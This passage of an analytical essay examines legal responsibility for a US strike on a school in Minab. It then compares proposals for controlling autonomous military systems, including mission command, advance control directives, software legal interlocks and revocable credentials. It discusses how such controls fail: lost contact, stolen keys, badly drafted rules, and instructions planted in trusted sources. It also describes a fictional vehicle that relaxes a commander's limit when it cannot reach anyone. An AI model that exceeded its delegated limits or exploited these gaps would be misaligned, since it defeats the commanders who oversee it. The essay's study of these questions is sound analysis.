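The case against the United States as a state is the easiest to make, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no guilty individual is identified. It requires showing only that those forces attacked a civilian building without doing everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective. Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the reported findings showed such a violation, and that the strike could not be dismissed as a blameless mistake.

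The United States could argue that the law requires only the verification that was feasible in the circumstances, and that its officers reasonably trusted their own intelligence agency. This defence is weak because satellites had recorded the changes for nine years, and it is weaker still if staff had received warnings about old data. It would be respectable if the school had opened only the month before.

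A state that violates the law of war owes reparation, including compensation, and must investigate and prosecute war crimes by its own forces. Iran would struggle to enforce these obligations in court. The United States does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it has ended the 1955 treaty under which Iran had sued it there. A settlement is still possible without a judgment. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the Vincennes shot down their airliner, without admitting legal liability.

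### The person who approved the strike

The name of the officer who approved the target is not public. To convict that officer of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to prove the officer's state of mind as well as the harm done. Human Rights Watch describes the standard as acting deliberately or recklessly. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway.

Authorities differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it, but the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Iran has joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. American practice is also narrower than the tribunal's. After a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. Its commander for the region said the term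 "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

The approving officer's responsibility would depend largely on what they saw. If the file listed the site only as a "naval facility", the officer made an honest mistake and the reasonable commander test may protect them. Approving the target without a new check comes much closer to recklessness if the file showed that nobody had checked the entry since 2013 and the same screen displayed an alert recommending a new check.

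A court martial could consider a lesser offence, dereliction of duty. The prosecution would have to show that a person had a specific duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. The charge could apply to an analyst responsible for updating the entry as well as to the officer who signed. The prosecution would have to establish clearly whose job it was to update the entry, but not that anyone foresaw that children would die.

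### The commander who should have known

Commanders answer for their own orders. They can also be guilty because of what subordinates do if it is proved that the subordinates committed a crime or were about to, and that the commander had effective control over them, knew or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it.

If every subordinate involved in the Minab strike was merely careless, there may be no underlying crime for the commander to have prevented. Software cannot count as the offender, because a program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A senior officer who personally decided to skip the new checks, however, would answer for that decision directly. CNN's report about ignored warnings is therefore the most important allegation for individual guilt, but the public has no documents with which to test it.

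If a subordinate committed a crime, the commander's duty to punish it continues after the strike. A commander who received findings in April that indicated a crime, and did nothing, could be liable even if that commander could not have been expected to know about the school in February.

### What the UN mission decided

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It saw no evidence of military use of the school, which it considered clearly identifiable as civilian. It said the failures to update the intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence, because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and was "acting recklessly as regards the possibility that this would happen".

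"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The mission's finding also concerns what "the US" knew, but knowledge in a large organisation is scattered among many people. One analyst knew that the site had changed, other staff had seen warnings about old data, and an officer approved the target. Their combined knowledge may amount to awareness of a substantial risk, but possibly no single person knew enough to be guilty.

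A prosecutor would have to show which warning reached which person and when. That would require records of who opened the file, what it displayed and who dismissed an alert, stored so that nobody could change them undetected.

### Developers

Palantir and Anthropic are the hardest to hold liable. In a criminal case, a prosecutor would have to prove at least that someone at one of the companies knowingly gave substantial help to a crime. Selling a general planning tool to a government would not normally be enough.

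Families could instead claim that a defective product caused the deaths, but they would first have to show a defect. If Maven accurately displayed what the DIA had entered, the fault lay in the entry, unless the contract required the software to flag old records and it didn't, or the company knew that its design hid how old the records were.

American law adds further obstacles. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier can escape liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Families of passengers on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down sued the government and the companies that had built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because American law does not allow such claims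 over combat operations in wartime, so it did not have to decide whether Aegis was defective. If families from Minab sued Palantir, a court would probably dismiss their case for the same reason.

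## Technical chains of command

Suppose the commander who ordered attacks on rocket launchers north of the river gives the task to a planning program at headquarters, which divides it among twelve drones. Forty minutes later the two sides agree on a ceasefire. The commander cancels the order, but four of the drones are behind a ridge with no radio link. Whether those four attack depends on decisions people made before launch, including what the program could pass on and how long a drone may act without contact.

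A technical chain of command is the software, credentials and records through which people give authority to a system, limit it and withdraw it. Several recent proposals use one to try to control how machines act on delegated authority, a problem armies have long had with human subordinates. The proposals differ most over what a machine should do when its orders no longer fit the situation and it cannot get new ones.

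### Mission command

Under mission command, a leader tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and they decide how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) traces the approach back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO now treats it as its overarching philosophy of command. The leader states the operation's purpose, method and desired result, which together make up the commander's intent. When the plan stops working, subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within that intent. Devitt (2023), in a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, warns against the alternative, citing the 1982 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where the British used a detailed, phased plan that nearly led to disaster.

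Commanders check that subordinates have understood their orders before sending them out. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two standard briefings. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, risks and the resources they need. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake.

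### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues want people to exercise what they call meaningful human command over machines. A person sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them. It may even split its task and delegate the parts to other machines. They distinguish this from meaningful human control, which they understand as a person supervising a system directly and being able to intervene. In their view, such control gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. It also depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam or attack.

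They illustrate this with a fictional ground vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly covered one and tells it to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message finally arrives.

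Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command, and for a wounded soldier it probably is. But the vehicle relaxed one of its limits when nobody could correct it. By the same reasoning, a drone sent to stop rocket fire might follow a launcher onto the excluded south bank if it could not reach anyone to ask. The order therefore needs to state which limits a machine may relax to serve the intent, such as journey time, and which it may not, such as the river boundary.

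The story is also weak evidence that machines can do this, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the vehicle to understand its orders. The tests of order-following described earlier could show whether a real vehicle would. In 2020 R. J. Bunker, writing for the Association of the United States Army, answered "yes and no" to whether each of four principles of mission command suited machines: shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and cite recent advances in AI as well as their story. They keep Bunker's "no" for mutual trust, since the vehicle cannot trust the commander in return.

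### Advance control directives

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, introduced the term "meaningful human command" three years earlier. She had in mind a more detailed kind of order, the advance control directive, in which a commander decides beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. It is modelled on advance care directives in medicine, in which people state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide.

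Preparing a directive takes a team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They rehearse the mission at a pace people can follow, slowing down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds or speeding up an undersea patrol that lasts weeks. The directive records the authorised missions, the conditions the system can operate in, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each function. It also covers safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and which records to keep for later review. For the launcher drone, it might specify what to do if a launcher parks beside a house or a second sensor disagrees with the first. Devitt expects these directives to spell out many more options than orders to human subordinates do.

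Like Schmitt and Thurnher's case for attacks without live approval, this approach responds to the demand for live control by moving the judgement to a time when people can think. By contrast, Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2021 for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, because the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to anticipate and limit.

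Experience in medicine supports that worry. Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what later happens. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will not revise what was agreed. This avoids the problem of changing wishes, but circumstances can still change. If a school bus breaks down beside the launcher, a directive helps only if its writers anticipated civilians arriving late and the drone can recognise them.

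Hepworth and colleagues add that a chain of human decisions always leads to the deployment of an autonomous weapon, so someone is always responsible. Tracing that chain identifies people to question afterwards, but it cannot stop the attack on the launcher beside the bus. A directive is most defensible as a fallback for the minutes without a link. Headquarters would still have to watch and intervene whenever the link worked.

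### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

A written directive has no effect on a drone that does not comply with it. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes enforcing such limits in software and, where possible, in an onboard chip. Its design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, is mainly for companies whose AI agents make deals with one another, but the paper includes a chapter on defence.

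First, a defence ministry enters the drone in an independent register as a system for which it is legally responsible. The entry contains a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint, to the system's identity and state. If someone retrains the model without authorisation, the fingerprint no longer matches at the next check, and the drone can lose its authority. The check would therefore reveal one of the problems described earlier, a unit using a different version from the one the lawyers reviewed.

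Australia's Defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions, outcomes and decisions of every AI-enabled function, and does not allow anyone to transfer accountability to a technology. Officers must document each delegation and handover, but they can choose the form of human control. The architecture would put the officer's name and the limits of the delegated authority in a signed mandate, so that a handover takes effect only when someone signs an amendment. An officer could still take over without learning, for example, that the drone fails in snow.

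The drone carries a credential, a signed digital permit that other systems can check to verify its authority. If a planning program directs several drones, each drone gets its own credential, derived from the program's and listed under it. Investigators could then trace an attack to the officer at the top of the chain even if the program no longer existed.

Planners write the mission in the usual format for orders and pair paragraphs with rules that software can execute. Each rule specifies a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and the notice it requires. For example, if the order limits the mission to the area north of a river, a rule forbids any target outside the polygon that marks that area. The commander's ordinary approval of the plan also serves as its digital signature.

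Before each act, a component outside the AI model, called the legal interlock, checks the act against these rules. It can allow the act, deny it or escalate it to a named person. If it lacks the information to decide, it can forward the question to a central system. When a person approves an escalated act, the interlock permits only that act. For some attacks, planners can require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

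With a rule that forbids firing without a new signed order, the interlock would have stopped the language model from attacking after the convoy had crossed the bridge, however the model had interpreted "hold". It works less well for rules that need judgement, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. The architecture lets a second AI model assess compliance with those rules, but the commander and the legal officer still decide on distinction and proportionality.

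The officer withdraws authority by revoking a credential, which also invalidates every credential derived from it. Revoking the planning program's credential would therefore cover all twelve drones, but it would take effect on each drone only when that drone received notice or its permit expired. The system logs every verdict, approval and revocation. Each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow, and anyone who kept a signed copy of an earlier state of the log can detect the change.

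### Authority that can only shrink

The central rule of delegation is that nobody can pass on more authority than they hold. Let A(0) be the set of acts the commander has authorised, and A(k) the set that a system may perform after k further delegations. The rule is

A(k+1) ⊆ A(k),

which means that every act permitted at one step was already permitted at the step before. One way to enforce it is to grant only the overlap between what the delegator holds and what the next system requests, R(k+1):

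A(k+1) = A(k) ∩ R(k+1).

An overlap with A(k) contains only elements of A(k), so the rule holds at each step. Therefore, A(k) ⊆ A(0) for a chain of any length.

Suppose the commander authorises attacks on launchers in sectors 1 to 4 from 06:00 to 12:00. The planning program receives this authority for sector 3 only, until 10:00. It then requests authority for a drone to attack launchers and radar trucks in sectors 3 and 4 from 08:00 to 11:00. The drone receives only the part of the request that falls within the program's own authority, so it may attack launchers in sector 3 from 08:00 to 10:00. Under the architecture, a request for more authority goes to a responsible person, who can grant it by signing an amendment. *Law at the Speed of AI* states the rule in words and leaves the formal proof to later work.

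The rule limits each drone but not the group. If a program that may fire four missiles authorizes each of twelve drones to fire up to four, no drone has more authority than the program, but together they could fire 48. The architecture allows group limits, but the drones need a communications link to keep a shared count. Without one, the program has to divide the four missiles in advance. If it assigns one each to four drones, the other eight may be the ones that find launchers.

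Delegating less authority to a drone isn't always safer, because the delegator could leave out permission to fly home or break off an attack. Planners therefore have to write these as duties that every drone inherits, not as permissions that a delegator can omit.

### A search-and-rescue drone loses contact

The defence chapter includes a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, in which an autonomous drone searches for people in the Alpine terrain of an unnamed state. Four rules run on a chip in the drone and two on a central system. Before launch, the central system sends the first four to the drone, which checks each manoeuvre against them and rejects any that would break one, with or without a link. Planners expect the mountains to block the signal. Once reconnected, the drone sends its records to the central system, which applies the other two rules to them.

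A drone that has lost contact can keep acting on a cancelled order. Suppose a drone takes off at 12:00 with authority to search one valley until 14:00, and loses contact at 12:40. At 13:00 the commander revokes its authority because a rescue helicopter is about to enter the valley. The drone doesn't receive the revocation, so it stays inside the valley, as its rules require, and may keep searching for another hour.

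The commander could have shortened this period with a "call-home clause", the architecture's term for a rule that ends the drone's authority if it goes too long without contact. With a ten-minute limit, the drone would have stopped searching at 12:50, before the helicopter arrived. But it would also have stopped if no helicopter had been coming, perhaps just before it found someone. A drone can keep using a revoked permit for as long as it is allowed to act without contact, so a shorter limit gives the commander more control but leaves the drone less time to search when it loses contact.

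The plan also needs one rule for searching or firing and another for flying to a safe place, so that a drone whose authority to search or fire has expired can still fly there instead of switching off in mid-air. For the four launcher drones behind the ridge, a sensible plan would disable the weapons when the time ran out and let the drones fly home, though it could not stop a missile already in flight.

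### Synthesized command and control

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025), of the US National Defense University, proposed a different model, which they called synthesized command. Systems that sort intelligence could have more freedom, but choosing and attacking targets would need immediate human evaluation and approval. Supervisors in the field would keep real-time contact and could override the system, which would store its decisions and their inputs for review. Annett and Giordano accepted that this would cause some delay, but argued that the delay would improve judgement.

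*Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), an opinion piece the same two researchers published eight months later, takes nearly the opposite view of approval. It calls the usual answer, that no machine may use lethal force without human approval, "as obvious as it is wrong". The researchers argue that by the time a person sees a proposed strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few choices. They now propose building the commander's preferences into the software from the start, so that those preferences shape every step. Their criticism of final approval is convincing, since an analyst who approves a name from a list has no say over which names were left off. But it supports adding control earlier, and doesn't show that final approval is useless.

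They describe the mechanism in terms borrowed from signal processing. A function A(f) represents the system's activity at each frequency f. (This A is unrelated to the sets of permitted acts above.) Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies stand for quick reactions. A second function, W(f), strengthens or weakens the activity at each frequency according to priorities and risk. In the simplest form, the resulting behaviour would be S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

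A rule of war seems hard to turn into such a weight. A filter that dampens quick reactions would dampen both firing at a decoy and breaking off an attack because a bus has appeared. A weight also discourages an act without forbidding it. Suppose the software gives a forbidden attack a value of 100 and waiting a value of 5. If it multiplies the attack's value by 0.1 and the value of waiting by 1, the attack still wins by 10 to 5, while a rule that denies the attack would stop it whatever its value. Annett and Giordano also mention fixed constraints, which could forbid such an attack, but they don't explain how these would combine with the weights. The article defines S(f) as the final behaviour in its text but as supervisory constraints under its diagram.

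### What exists so far

None of the four proposals has published evidence from a military system.

| Proposal | Built | Tested | Described only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human command | None reported | None reported | The evacuation vehicle and its orders |
| Advance control directives | War-game software that could help commanders rehearse | No directive reported | The planning process and the document |
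| Autonomy Under Law Architecture | A version for simulations | Simulations under way, no results yet | The search-and-rescue drone and coalition use |
| Synthesized command and control | None reported | None reported | The weighting model |

The war-game software described in Devitt's chapter corrupts sensor reports and delays messages, which could show a commander how a plan fails when information is wrong. Its developers had more work to do before they could start validating it.

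The Autonomy Under Law Architecture is the most developed. A supercomputing facility is running simulations that compare the harm AI agents cause with and without the architecture. Even a good result would not show how an armed drone performs under jamming. *Law at the Speed of AI* also invites governments to discuss the technology in commercial confidence, which is another reason for independent testing.

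The best related evidence comes from chatbots. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino, whose work the proposal cites, tested four leading AI models that answered questions for Australian state governments. They put a layer of fixed rules between the models and their users. Across about 12,600 scored responses, every model did better with the layer. This supports putting rules outside the model, but the researchers limit their recommendations to single answers and exclude systems that act with much autonomy.

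The proposal's tables describe attacks that need two officers' approval and rules of engagement written as clauses, but it leaves its hardest military case, lethal autonomous weapons, to a later paper. It also states that a weapon under the architecture would still need a legal review under Article 36.

### What a rule can check

An interlock can check the time against a clock and use satellite positioning to check the area, although an enemy may falsify the position by sending false signals. It has no comparable way to check whether an object is a military vehicle, so a clause that permits attacks on "military vehicles" has to rely on a recognition model, which can be wrong. In the earlier drone survey, 990 of 1,080 alerts were wrong. If the clause accepted the detector's labels and all the objects were inside the permitted area, the interlock would allow attacks on all 990 misidentified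 objects.

Requiring a high score doesn't solve this. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it has detected a set of cardboard wheels that an enemy put there to fool it. A better clause would also require a second sensor that fails in different ways, and require any disagreement between the two to be escalated.

Verified data can still be wrong. The architecture would register intelligence files and reject any whose fingerprint had changed. This protects against tampering, but it would accept an entry like the one that still labelled the school in Minab as military, because nobody had altered it. Kereopa-Yorke and other colleagues found that a layer that presented all its registered sources as authoritative made models more vulnerable to instructions planted in those sources. Adding an integrity check and another required field in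 the answers removed the problem in the affected cases.

Software can enforce a limit on the age of target data, for example by blocking an attack on any building whose record nobody has checked against a new image in the past 30 days. Unlike an alert, this would stop the attack until someone did the check or signed a change to the rule, and that person's name would be logged in either case. Staff in a hurry might still confirm the record without looking at the image.

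The log can also have gaps. A drone out of contact sends its records when the link returns, so if an enemy shoots it down or it destroys itself in an attack before then, investigators lose everything recorded since the last contact. For one-way attack drones, the lost records could include the decision investigators most want to examine. According to the proposal, a compromised interlock could also forge or suppress the records it creates.

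### Wrong clauses and stolen keys

*Law at the Speed of AI* warns that poor drafting can do more harm than the architecture prevents. If an order forbids attacks within 500 metres of a school or a hospital, and the programmer writes "and" instead of "or", the rule protects only places near both. A lawyer who reads the order will find nothing wrong, and all twelve drones will have the same error. The interlock will then allow an attack beside a school that a human crew might have queried.

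A back brief for machines could catch such errors. Planners could run the finished rules on a few hundred invented cases and show the commander on a map which attacks the rules would allow. The commander could then spot an allowed attack beside a school with no hospital nearby. Having a language model repeat the order, as the evacuation vehicle does, is not enough, because the model may repeat it correctly even if the rules are wrong.

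Escalation can also loosen the rules on what a system may do without asking. The architecture includes a component that learns from an officer's decisions. It cannot widen a system's authority itself, but if the officer keeps approving one kind of act, it can propose a change that would allow such acts without further approval. The officer has to approve the change only once. This saves a careful officer time, but if the officer has approved every request in 20 seconds, the change would create a standing permission based on hasty decisions.

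Digital signatures create another risk, since anyone who steals a commander's key can sign orders that look genuine. The proposal mentions an ancient version of this problem from the Chinese state of Qin, where a commander could normally mobilise fifty or more armoured soldiers only after matching his half of a bronze tiger with the ruler's half. In another story from the period, the general Jin Bi doubted an order to hand over his army of 100,000, although the halves matched, because his replacement had arrived in a single carriage. Software that checked only the match would have accepted the order. The architecture also tests each act against the mission's rules, so a stolen drone credential would not by itself permit an attack outside them, but a thief who could sign new rules would be much more dangerous.

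Requiring two officers' keys reduces this risk but makes a lawful order harder to give. Suppose each key has a 1 per cent chance of being in enemy hands, each officer is reachable 90 per cent of the time, and all these chances are independent. The chance that an enemy held both keys would be one in 10,000, but both officers would be reachable only 81 per cent of the time. If any two of three officers were enough, at least two would be reachable about 97 per cent of the time, but the chance that the enemy held at least two keys would rise to about three in 10,000. The extra officers would add little protection if all three keys were on the same network, because one breach could expose them all.

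### Allies and delay

A coalition has to make more of these choices because its members have different rules. One state might forbid autonomous attacks on people while its ally permits them. The architecture would let each state register its own systems and put its restrictions in a shared agreement. The interlocks on both sides would apply the same version of that agreement. The restriction would also have to cover data, because otherwise the first state's drone could find a group of fighters and pass their position to the ally's drone, which would attack them.

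For most acts, the two allies' systems compare their decisions only afterwards. If one ally's drone runs an old version of the rules, the mismatch appears in the log after the strike. For selected kinds of attack, states can require both systems to agree first, but this needs a working link between them. States would also have to decide whose central system settles questions under the shared agreement, and the proposal leaves open how to make that system neutral. Until every ally joins, a system that deals only with registered partners might reject a genuine warning from an ally that has not joined.

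No one has yet measured how long each check takes. A few milliseconds would hardly matter for a drone searching a valley but could matter for a ship's missile defences. Questions that need a person take much longer. If 12 drones each escalate 10 decisions an hour, one officer has 30 seconds for each. The architecture lets the commander limit the rate. At 12 an hour, the officer would have five minutes for each decision, but the other 108 would go unanswered, and the interlock could then narrow what the drones may do or require a second approver. The limit protects the officer's judgement but leaves some real launchers alone, and a commander whose troops are under rocket fire will be tempted to raise it.
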